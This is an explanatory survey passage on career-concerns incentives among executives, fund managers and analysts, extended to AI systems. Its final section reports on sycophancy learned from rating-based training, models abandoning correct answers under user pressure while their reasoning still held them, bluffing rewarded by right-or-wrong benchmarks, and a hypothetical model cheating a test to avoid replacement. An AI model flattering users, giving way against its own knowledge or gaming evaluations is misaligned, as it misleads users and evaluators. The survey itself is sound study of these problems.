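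They found that victory did help leaders stay in office. But contrary to the other prediction, leaders at low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders at high risk. An average leader had roughly a 1 percent chance of starting one in any year.

This is strong evidence against the idea that political danger generally makes leaders aggressive. It is weaker evidence about leaders who are already losing a war, where the theory is most plausible, because the test concerns starting crises. The method also relies on causal assumptions, such as that a leader's age affects his risk of losing office but does not directly affect his willingness to start a crisis.

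Haynes (2017), in *Diversionary conflict*, examined which states embattled leaders confront. Leaders trying to rally the public against an enemy would be expected to choose neighbours and traditional rivals, while those trying to prove their competence would choose powerful states, because success against a weak one proves little. Haynes found substantial support for the second pattern and little for the first. The two studies can both be right, since threatened leaders may start fewer conflicts but choose stronger opponents.

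In *War and the Reelection Motive*, Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013) found that leaders in their final permitted term were more likely to start conflicts than leaders who could still seek re-election. The final-term leaders could not stay in office by winning a war, so they weren't gambling for resurrection. The result suggests that the prospect of an election more often restrains leaders than pushes them into war.

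### Why a failing bank is different

Economists use the same phrase for a bank that is close to insolvency, but there the incentive comes from limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and has assets of 95. If it takes no risk, its owners get nothing. A gamble that turns the assets into 130 with probability 0.3 and 60 with probability 0.7 lowers their average value to 81, but the gamble is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 to the owners because the depositors or their insurer bear the losses.

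The banker in this example would have the same incentive to gamble even if everyone already knew the banker's ability. Requiring the owners to put in more of their own money would reduce this gambling, but it would not stop a salaried manager from gambling to save her job. A manager of a failing bank may have both motives, so her behaviour alone cannot show which one matters. The next section covers how fund managers who are behind their rivals choose how much risk to take.

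### The projects that nobody proposes

Most organisations worry more about excessive caution than about desperate gambles, and excessive caution is harder to detect. A failed recommendation is recorded under someone's name, but Lukyanov and colleagues point out that there is no such record of the value of a project nobody proposed.

An adviser's success rate can be misleading. Suppose 100 projects each gain or lose 10, and an adviser's confidence in them is spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. If she recommends every project above 0.5, half go ahead, 62.5 percent of those succeed, and the organisation earns 125 on average. If she recommends only those above 0.7, ten go ahead and her success rate rises to 72.5 percent, but the organisation earns only 45 on average, almost two thirds less.

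The organisation could carry out a few rejected projects at random to check her judgement. But rejected projects would succeed 37.5 percent of the time under the first adviser and 47.5 percent under the second, and the organisation would need about a hundred trials to distinguish those rates with any confidence. Checking is more practical when someone else carries out the rejected project, for example when a rival publisher accepts a book.

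The problem may be worse for respected advisers. As an earlier section explained, *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) finds conditions under which they need stronger evidence before they recommend a risk. The paper gives the confidence they require as

required confidence = loss from failure / (gain from success + bonus for success + loss from failure)

where the gain and the loss are changes in the value of reputation. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, no bonus and a value proportional to reputation, an adviser with a reputation of 0.5 needs a confidence of 0.60. One with a reputation of 0.8 gains only 0.09 from success and loses 0.23 from failure, so she needs 0.72. In both cases the required confidence equals the success rate that evaluators expect from someone with her reputation. People expect more from a respected adviser, so an ordinary risk is more likely to disappoint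 them.

The chance that clients follow her advice multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so it drops out of the formula. The result therefore depends on how the sizes of the gain and the loss change with reputation. The paper's intuition, that respected advisers are cautious because clients act on their advice more often, does not explain it.

The formula also treats the reputations after success and failure as fixed. If evaluators adjusted them as the adviser became more selective, the example would unravel like Holmstrom's second one, and she would recommend nothing. To prevent this, she needs a bonus or some other stake in success. The prediction that respected advisers are more cautious is plausible, but the model supports it only with these additions.

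Making a project easier to carry out may even lead an expert to stay silent. In *Endogenous Vindication*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026) consider a client who needs an expert's certificate to start a project and then chooses how hard to work on it. Suppose an able expert's favourable assessments are right with probability 0.9, a less able one's with probability 0.6, and the expert's reputation is 0.5. If the client's effort gives a sound project a 0.3 chance of success, a failure lowers her reputation only to 0.47, because poor execution probably caused it. If effort becomes easier and the client works hard enough to raise that chance to 0.9, a failure lowers her reputation to 0.29. A success raises it to 0.60 in both cases.

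The expert may then withhold the certificate, and the client loses the project because it became cheaper. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen but do not claim that it usually does. Their result requires an expert who is risk-averse about her future income and a client who cannot go ahead without her. If the value of her income were proportional to her reputation, she would always release a certificate the client could use.

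Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, describe an adviser who warns that a task is hard. Workers who know the standard method may try it, which tests her warning. After one test improves her reputation, she withholds the next project until knowledge of the standard method has been lost. Later workers then use an expensive method that succeeds whether or not she was right. This result also relies on aversion to career risk, and it comes from a constructed example, so it shows only that such behaviour is possible.

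### Paying after failure

Lukyanov and colleagues propose an unusual remedy for caution, paying the adviser when a project she recommended fails. In their model she already shares a little in the organisation's gains and losses, but concern for her reputation makes her reject some worthwhile projects. The organisation wants to persuade her to recommend the projects she is least sure about.

Suppose the organisation wants her to recommend every project she thinks has more than a 50 percent chance of success, and 62.5 percent of the projects she then recommends succeed. It can make a borderline recommendation worth an extra $1 to her on average by promising either $2 after a success or $2 after a failure, because she considers both equally likely. The success bonus mostly goes to recommendations she would have made anyway, and since most recommended projects succeed, it costs an average of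 $1.25 per recommendation. The failure payment costs an average of only $0.75.

This argument doesn't depend on her disliking risk. The payment for failure doesn't have to be cash, since a guarantee that she will keep her job if an approved project fails has the same effect. If the organisation can pay only a limited amount after failure, it should pay that full amount and make up the rest with a bonus for success.

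The best failure payment never removes all the excess caution. A project at the efficient cutoff breaks even on average, so forgoing it loses nothing, while a slightly smaller payment saves money on every failure. In the paper's numerical illustration, the adviser requires a confidence of 0.525 without the payment and 0.508 with it, and the efficient level is 0.5. The failure payment costs 39 percent less than a success bonus with the same effect.

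By the same figures, the original caution reduced the value of the organisation's projects by only about 1 percent. The loss is small partly because the proof requires the adviser's own stake in success to be fairly large compared with her career concerns. That requirement excludes people like Holmstrom's manager, who has no stake in the project and is the most cautious of all.

An organisation can also protect an adviser by reviewing her recommendations in private. If outsiders see a reviewer veto a project, they think as badly of her as if the project had failed. If they can't distinguish a veto from a decision not to propose anything, her reputation suffers less. Lukyanov and colleagues found that private review reduces the payments needed to encourage her to propose projects, but in their illustration a reviewer who catches just 5 percent of bad projects removes the need for encouragement,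 and a stricter one would make her too bold.

### What tolerance of failure costs

A large payment for failure can lead managers to invest in projects they know are bad. In the example based on Caruana and Celentani's model, the bad manager declined a profitable project because declining was worth 1 to her and investing only 0.30. If the company paid only after failures, it would have to pay 1.75 in the same units to get her to invest. But a good manager who foresaw a failure would then invest to collect the payment. The company can safely pay no more than 1 after a failure, so it also has to pay 0.5 after a success to get the bad manager to invest. Caruana and Celentani also found that generous pay after poor results can only partly correct the distortion.

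Payments for failure may also lead advisers to do less research. Lukyanov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the quality of an adviser's information depends only on her ability. In Holmstrom's first example, a success is worth 0.42 more in reputation than a failure, so research that raises the chance of success by 0.2 is worth 0.083 to the manager. A failure payment of 0.2 cuts this to 0.043. Such payments are therefore safer where the organisation can check that the adviser did the research, for example by reading her analysis before the result is known.

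Guaranteeing someone's job has another drawback, because failure is evidence of low ability. After a failure, the manager in the first example has a 0.25 chance of being able and a 0.5 chance of succeeding next time, compared with 0.6 for a newcomer. The guarantee retains the 40 percent of managers who fail, so it lowers the average success rate in the next period by 4 percentage points. A company might accept that to get many good projects, but probably not if one failure could be disastrous.

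A payment after failure is the wrong remedy for a manager who is already gambling. If her reputation is 0.5 and she needs 0.6 to keep her post, the payment makes the gamble even more attractive. She would instead need a way to keep the post, or leave it on good terms, without taking the risk.

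## Evidence from executives, fund managers and analysts

Researchers can test three claims of career concerns theory against real careers: that people's results affect what happens to them later, that results matter more when evaluators are less sure of someone's ability, and that people behave differently because of this. Evidence for one claim need not support the others. For example, a board may dismiss executives after bad years without the threat of dismissal changing how they work.

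### Results and later careers

Research in the 1980s established that companies tend to replace American chief executives after poor share-price performance. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, by Chevalier and Ellison, reviews this work and also cites Kaplan and Reishus, who found in 1990 that executives with poor results were less likely to join other companies' boards.

Boards do not separate ability from luck as carefully as the models assume. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan's *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015) found that boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the whole industry had done badly. A board that can see the industry's results should subtract them from the firm's when judging its chief executive, unless bad times reveal more about a manager than good times do.

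Mutual funds offer more detail, because they publish their returns and their managers' names. Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers who each ran a growth or growth-and-income fund alone in January of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if he left the fund and then either disappeared from the industry's records or ran less money elsewhere. The average risk of termination was 15.5 percent a year. Some of these managers probably chose to leave, but only 4 of the 98 who disappeared were over 60, so few were retiring.

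For a manager of average age, 44, a return ten percentage points below average, after adjusting for market movements, raised the risk of termination by about 7 percentage points. In the 109 cases where Chevalier and Ellison knew the month of departure, the average annualised return was −6.1 percent before the manager left and −0.5 percent afterwards, so the bad results came under the departing manager rather than his replacement.

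Evaluators also respond to things other than results. *Performance Isn't Everything* (Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche, 2014) found that returns and inflows of money largely determined fund managers' careers, but that women were less likely to be promoted than otherwise similar men and had shorter tenures. The difference was larger for women who co-managed funds. Outsiders can't see who contributed what to a team's results, so prejudice may affect their judgments more.

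*Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) used the earnings forecasts of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages from 1983 to 2000. It ranked each forecast against those of other analysts who followed the same company, then related analysts' past scores to moves into and out of the ten most prestigious brokerages. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, 7.8 percent of those at the top ten moved down in an average year, and 2.7 percent of those elsewhere moved up. The table shows how these chances varied with an analyst's record.

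| Analyst's record | Chance of moving down | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | +4.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Most accurate tenth | −2.5 points (not significant) | +1.1 points |
| Most optimistic tenth, with accuracy held constant | −3.2 points | +2.5 points |

Analysts' accuracy relative to other analysts mattered, but their absolute accuracy predicted neither kind of move, as we would expect if brokerages allow for some companies being harder to forecast. Brokerages seem to make such allowances better than boards do when judging chief executives.

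Optimism probably helps an analyst's career because it helps her employer sell shares and win investment-banking business. Inaccuracy did less harm to the careers of analysts who covered companies their own employers had taken public, and less harm after 1995, when technology shares were booming. The evidence for both differences is weaker than the evidence for the main results. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts were less likely to lose their jobs if they began with optimistic forecasts and turned pessimistic just before a company announced its earnings, which makes it easier for the company to beat expectations. An analyst may therefore bias a forecast to help her career without trying to seem able.

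### When evaluators know less

If employers are learning about ability, one bad year should matter less for someone with a long record. It should also matter less because experienced people have already kept their jobs through earlier evaluations, so their reputations tend to be further above the level at which an employer would replace them.

As predicted, Chevalier and Ellison found that a ten-point shortfall in performance raised a 34-year-old fund manager's risk of termination by 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a 44-year-old. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts.

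Investors treated funds in a similar way. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that an extra percentage point of return brought in new money over the next year worth about 7 percent of assets for funds no more than a year old, and about 2 percent for funds more than nine years old. The decline with age was uneven, and funds aged four to six years gained almost as much as the newest ones.

Employers may have other reasons to tolerate a bad year from an older manager. He may have allies who protect him whatever the company thinks of his ability. Chevalier and Ellison found that a manager's time at his current fund made no difference once they controlled for his age. This is mild evidence against that explanation, but the tenure data were poor.

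A fund company may also dismiss managers to please its customers. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that replacing a manager after a bad year cut the resulting outflow of money by about half. Most of the research they cite found little sign that good fund performance persists, so a company might replace a manager even if it doubted that anyone could pick shares well. The manager's incentive is the same either way, since he loses his job after poor returns. But dismissals made to please customers would be evidence about what customers believe, not about how well employers learn.

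Entrenchment does not easily explain how share prices behave over a chief executive's tenure. When investors are unsure of a new chief executive's ability, each piece of news about the company also changes their opinion of her, so the price should move more. In *Learning about CEO Ability and Stock Return Volatility* (2015), Yihui Pan, Tracy Yue Wang and Michael Weisbach found that prices became less volatile over an executive's tenure, and that investors learned faster when they were initially less sure of her ability.

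### Do people respond?

Employers appear to act as if career incentives matter. These incentives fade as retirement approaches, so bonuses should grow to replace them. Gibbons and Murphy tested this in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (1991), the working paper behind their 1992 article, by comparing chief executives' pay with their companies' share-price performance. They found support for the prediction that the link between the two is strongest close to retirement.

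This evidence is indirect because it concerns how boards designed pay, not how hard anyone worked. Chevalier and Ellison cite a contrary study by Kahn and Sherer, which found that managers' bonuses at one industrial company responded more to performance ratings when the managers had less seniority. Chevalier and Ellison also credit Dewatripont and colleagues with the point that career incentives and bonuses reinforce each other under other assumptions about ability and effort. Under those assumptions, a career-concerns model could have predicted the opposite of what Gibbons and Murphy found, so their result is less decisive.

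Chevalier and Ellison studied fund managers, whose portfolios show their behaviour directly. They first estimated how taking risks would affect a manager's chance of termination. For managers under 45, each percentage point of market-adjusted return below zero raised the probability of termination by 1.7 percentage points, while each point above zero lowered it by only 0.3. If a young manager takes a gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing five points, his probability of termination therefore rises by 8.6 points if he loses and falls by 1.6 if he wins, an average increase of 3.5 points. The same gamble makes almost no difference to an older manager's probability of termination.

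Companies also judged young managers by how conventional their portfolios were. If a 35-year-old's mix of industries was one standard deviation more unusual than average, his risk of termination rose by 4.5 percentage points when he did worse than the market, beyond the effect of the poor return itself. It rose by 2.0 points when he beat the market, though that estimate could be due to chance. Success with an unusual mix raised a young manager's chance of promotion by 1.9 points, which offsets some of the danger, but that estimate comes from a sample with only 38 promotions.

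Younger managers behaved in line with these incentives. The industry mix of a manager ten years younger than average was about 11 percent closer to that of similar funds. A manager ten years older than average took about 7 percent more unsystematic risk, the part of a fund's ups and downs not caused by the market as a whole.

Hong and colleagues found a similar incentive among analysts. At the same level of accuracy, inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for bold forecasts. According to Hong and Kubik's account of the study, inexperienced analysts also made fewer bold forecasts.

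Young chief executives seem to do the opposite. In *Career Concerns and the Busy Life of the Young CEO* (2017), Li, Low and Makhija found that they were more likely than older ones both to enter new lines of business and to leave existing ones. This fits Prendergast and Stole's prediction that newcomers are impetuous, which the evidence on fund managers contradicts. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that young fund managers do not yet know their own ability, whereas Prendergast and Stole assumed that managers do. Chief executives may know theirs better because they have been promoted so far, which would reconcile the results. But none of these researchers observed what the managers believed about their own ability, so the theory could have explained either finding.

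New managers may also want evaluators to learn quickly. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* models fund managers who choose between short-term and long-term investments. Short-term investments reveal skill sooner. Newcomers who turn out to be good benefit from this, and those who turn out to be bad can leave the industry. Many unskilled newcomers therefore crowd into short-term strategies and lower the returns on those strategies. Data on American funds support the model's predictions.

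### Funds that are behind at mid-year

A fund manager who is behind his rivals in June can try to catch up by taking more risk. Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks tested whether managers do this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using 334 growth-oriented American funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility over the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead.

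In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997), Chevalier and Ellison estimated how much new money a fund could expect at each level of annual return, and from this worked out whether it would gain or lose by taking more risk in the last months of the year. They then compared the shares that funds held in September and December, and found that funds changed their riskiness in the direction that would attract more money. The fund company gains from this distortion, but the manager's fear for his own job may discourage it.

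Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele examined that conflict in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking* (2009). A simple example shows why the balance can change. Suppose a manager who is behind can take a gamble that is equally likely to win him a bonus or leave him further behind. He can lose his job only if the gamble fails, and losing it would cost him as much as four bonuses. On average, he gains from gambling as long as the chance of dismissal after a failure is below 25 percent. He might gamble in a good year, when that chance is 10 percent, and play safe in a bad year, when it is 40 percent.

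Kempf and colleagues found that fund managers who were behind at mid-year increased their portfolio risk relative to those who were ahead when the risk of dismissal was low, and reduced it when that risk was high. Because these responses offset each other, a study that pooled both kinds of year could find little effect even if managers responded strongly in each.

Measuring risk is a problem for this whole line of research. In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001), Jeffrey Busse reproduced the mid-year effect with monthly returns but found no sign of it with daily returns, which measure volatility over half a year much more precisely. He attributed the monthly result to a statistical bias. The comparison of September and December portfolios avoids that bias because it uses the shares that funds actually held.

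### Ageing, survivors and explicit pay

The best supported of the theory's three claims is that people's results affect their careers. This holds in every occupation covered here, and researchers can test it without knowing anyone's motives. The claim that people change their behaviour in response has the weakest support, because most of the evidence compares younger people with older ones, who differ in many other ways.

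Older managers may take more risk on average because cautious managers are more likely to leave, even if no manager's risk-taking changes with age. Suppose half of new managers take a risk of 4 and half take a risk of 6. If 20 percent of the cautious managers and 15 percent of the bold ones leave each year, the average risk among those who remain rises from 5 to 5.3 after ten years. That 6 percent increase is nearly as large as the difference Chevalier and Ellison found between managers ten years apart in age.

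In their data, however, managers who took more risk were no more or less likely to be dismissed, and young managers with unconventional portfolios were more likely to be dismissed. Such dismissals would make the surviving group more conventional, which is the opposite of what they found. 401k Specialist's *Squeamish Mutual Fund Managers Get Axed Quicker* describes research by Andriy Bodnaruk and Andrei Simonov which suggests that caution can also end a career, since managers with an unusually strong dislike of losses lose their jobs sooner than others. A researcher would need to follow the same managers for years to see how much each kind of selection matters.

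People may also become bolder because they get better at the job. An analyst with good contacts and a tested method has more reason to disagree with the consensus than a beginner does. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more common among analysts with more experience and among those with a record of accuracy. They consider this consistent with theories based on career concerns and on ability. Career concerns and growing ability would each make boldness rise with experience, even in a study that followed the same analysts over time.

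*Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) finds that analysts' forecasts show strong herding after a change of job, with no significant effect on accuracy overall. Ageing can't explain the herding, because an analyst who has just changed jobs is not much older or more experienced than before. She may be protecting her reputation with a new employer who knows less about her, but the researchers suggest that she may be responding to an unfamiliar workplace.

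Performance pay could also explain why older managers take more risk. Companies may give them larger bonuses for high returns, and Chevalier and Ellison had no data on managers' contracts, so they could not rule this out. Linlin Ma, Yuehua Tang and Juan-Pedro Gómez examined pay disclosures from more than 4,500 American funds in *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (2019) and found that most managers had explicit performance incentives. Explicit and career incentives are also hard to separate in principle. *Aligning Ambition and Incentives* (Koch and Peyrache, 2008) shows that a company may design its contracts partly to keep outsiders unsure of its employees' abilities, which changes the employees' career incentives too.

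### Laboratory markets and changes in the rules

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by assigning ability at random. Bernd Irlenbusch and Dirk Sliwka studied the theory in the laboratory in *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (2006). Alexander Koch, Albrecht Morgenstern and Philippe Raab then tested Holmstrom's model in *Career Concerns Incentives* (2009). They found that signal jamming gave participants playing workers a reason to supply effort, although participants took time to stop making mistakes. On average, beliefs about effort were close to actual effort, as equilibrium requires. Participants playing employers tended to pay slightly too much, because the highest bidder for a worker was often the one who had overestimated him.

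This laboratory result is the cleanest evidence that uncertainty about ability can motivate effort by itself, since neither age nor selection can explain it. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in real jobs, because a laboratory career lasts an hour or two and pays modest sums, and the experimenter explains how ability, effort and luck combine, which no real employer can do.

Changes in the law let researchers study real careers with some of the control of a laboratory. Horton, Serafeim and Wu studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might later employ them. The analysts made relatively optimistic forecasts for these banks early in the year and pessimistic ones later, a sequence that Ke and Yu had linked to job security. They did not do this for companies that were unlikely to hire them. The pattern became stronger after a 2003 settlement in which American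 regulators separated research from investment banking at the largest firms. Differences in age and talent cannot explain the pattern, because the study compared forecasts by the same analysts, so this is good evidence that careers affect behaviour. But the analysts were apparently trying to please a future employer, whereas the theory of career concerns is about trying to seem able.

A European reform comes closer to testing the reward for ability. Since 2018, the MiFID II rules have required investment firms to pay for research separately instead of receiving it along with trading services. Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota, in *Should Information Be Sold Separately?* (2021), found that fewer analysts then covered each large company, that inaccurate analysts dropped out, and that those who stayed became more accurate. Selection alone can't explain the improvement among those who stayed, so some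 analysts seem to have worked harder or differently once clients had to decide whether their research was worth paying for. But the remaining analysts may also have had better access to companies because there were fewer of them, and the reform changed how much brokerages earned from accuracy as well as how accuracy affected an analyst's reputation.

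## AI systems judged on how capable and reliable they seem

Customers and testers judge an AI system much as brokerages judge an analyst, from results that only partly reflect ability. Career concerns can arise only if someone or something foresees those judgements and acts accordingly. Training can also produce similar behaviour in AI systems without any foresight.

| What adapts | Evaluator | Reward | Hidden action |
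|---|---|---|---|
| A developer seeking sales | Customers, investors, outside testers | Revenue and funding | Choosing which scores to publish |
| A model shaped by training | Human raters, automated graders | Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common | Flattery, guessing, exploiting a faulty test |
| A model that reasons about its own future | Testers, its developer | Continued use | Any of these, chosen for its consequences |

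A developer that publishes only its best benchmark score has career concerns in the strict sense. A model would also have them if it cheated on a test because it had inferred that its developer would replace it after a poor result.

A trained model can do the same things without considering its future. Developers score its answers during training and adjust it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If flattery scores well, the model will flatter more. Holmstrom's manager, by contrast, works to raise next year's wage.

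The remedy depends on whether a model distorts results in response to incentives or out of a habit from training. A manager who learns that nobody will look at a result no longer has a reason to distort it, but a trained habit persists until further training changes it. A researcher could try to tell incentives from habit by changing what a model knows about the consequences of a test while keeping the task the same.

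### How ratings can teach agreement

Sycophancy in AI models means agreeing with or flattering users when the facts don't justify it. Developers often train chat models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called the preference model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

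Suppose a user is mistaken, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with him to one that corrects him 55 percent of the time. They may enjoy agreement, or they may not know the truth and take agreement as a sign of accuracy, as the public did with the flood defences. In a standard mathematical description of this training,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (0.55/0.45)^k

where k is larger the harder the developer optimises for the ratings. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 55 percent of the time if k is 1 and 88 percent if k is 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model. If 55 percent of raters had preferred the correction, a k of 10 would have cut agreement to 12 percent.

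Evaluators in Holmstrom's model subtract the effort they expect. A preference model makes no such correction for flattery unless its designers build one in.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98 percent of questions. In 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although they also favoured truthful answers. Optimising harder against the preference model for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, so optimising for human ratings does not always make an assistant more sycophantic.

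In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it scored well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

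Users' approval thus influenced both the model's training and OpenAI's decision to release it. The company's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy at the time. OpenAI's account is its own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from that of the other changes.

More recent research suggests that raters favor agreement less than this story implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot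 Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference for agreement depends a lot on who does the rating.

These gaps don't rule out human ratings as a cause, since strong optimisation can magnify a small preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so they could not measure how much sycophancy would result. They did train a small model on an AI judge's scores. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, and in 36.9 percent when they emphasised the opposite values. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to produce this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

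Training data can pass on sycophancy even when it doesn't reward agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined preference data in which 5.93 percent of preferred answers and 6.41 percent of rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6 percent of the time. Models trained on the data still became more sycophantic, apparently because of a faint signal spread across many examples. A developer therefore can't make its data safe just by removing examples of flattery.

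### How easily current models give way

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than other people did (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*). How much a model defers to a user depends on what it knows about the user and how the user argues.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message containing a doubtful claim, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Prendergast's worker gave less useful reports after he overheard his manager's opinion, and a profile can have a similar effect by indicating what the user would like to hear. The profiles and messages were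 synthetic, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Persistent argument can also lead a model to assert a false claim. In Tang, Wei and colleagues' *SPINE* (2026), a language model played a user who held a false belief and argued for it over as many as 25 turns, adapting each message to the last reply. The researchers counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the false claim as its own view. They also counted as collapses the 2 to 8 percent of questions on which these models failed to give the correct fact at the start. The table shows the results for 100 questions with a false premise.

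| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

The models resisted better when the user pressed them to endorse a stereotype, with collapse rates of 20 to 62 percent after 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have biased its own results, but a human who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88 of them. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are probably closer to everyday use.

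Some of the models produced readable reasoning before each reply. In 50 to 89 percent of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, that reasoning still contained the correct position. They concluded that the model was choosing to please the user. This is good evidence that the collapses weren't due to ignorance, but it doesn't show that the model was reasoning about its future. Training that rewarded agreeable replies could produce the same gap between reasoning and reply.

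A single sycophancy score can be misleading. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged 11 recent models' answers to moral questions and compared the results with a control in which each model simply answered again, to exclude changes that would have happened without pressure. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control, and Claude Haiku 4.5 13 points more often. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the differences were 5 points for GPT-5 mini and 22 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

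Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where changing an answer can improve it. Under pressure, one model reworked its answers and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. An evaluator who counted only changed answers would treat the two models alike.

Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, where a higher score is worse. Anthropic's own audit, cited in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 on a ten-point scale, slightly better than Opus 5 at 1.77. The two studies used different scales, so their scores aren't comparable.

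### Grading that rewards a guess

Experts in an earlier section bluffed because admitting ignorance would have made them look less able. For a language model, the scoring rule alone can favour bluffing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a tiny chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

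Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, each with four options. One can reliably answer 65 and leaves the rest blank, so it scores 65. The other can reliably answer only 60, but it guesses on the remaining 40 and gets about 10 of them right. It scores about 70 and ranks higher, even though it can reliably answer fewer questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If its chance of being right is c, the expected score from answering is

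c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is above t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The guessing model's score falls to 70 − 3 × 30, or −20, while the abstaining model keeps its 65.

An evaluator can sometimes correct for guessing without changing the scoring rule. About three in four blind guesses fail on a four-option test, so if a model gets 70 answers right and 30 wrong, the wrong answers suggest about 10 lucky guesses. Subtracting those from the 70 leaves about 60 answers that the model knew. The correction requires knowing how often blind guesses succeed, which evaluators don't know for open-ended questions, and it fails if the model was confident in some of its wrong answers.

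Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as either right or wrong. Their proof concerns the best response to such a test, but it doesn't measure how much benchmarks influenced any particular model's training. A developer could publish scores on right-or-wrong benchmarks and still penalise errors during training. Customers may also penalise errors by abandoning a model that misleads them. Kalai and colleagues concede that their proposed rule treats all errors as equally serious, and that the ideal penalty would depend on how much harm an error does in each use.

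Later experiments support the training part of the argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A very high reward would presumably teach a model to abstain too often, like the managers in an earlier section who declined good projects when declining was safe.

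*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes having the model state its confidence p with every answer. One version of the training reward is

reward = correct − (p − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, stating a confidence of 0.6 earns it 0.36 on average, and claiming certainty earns only 0.20. Users can then ignore any answer below the level of confidence they need. A conventional leaderboard would still rank models by their number of correct answers, so a developer seeking sales would gain little there from this kind of honesty.

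### When a model cheats on the test

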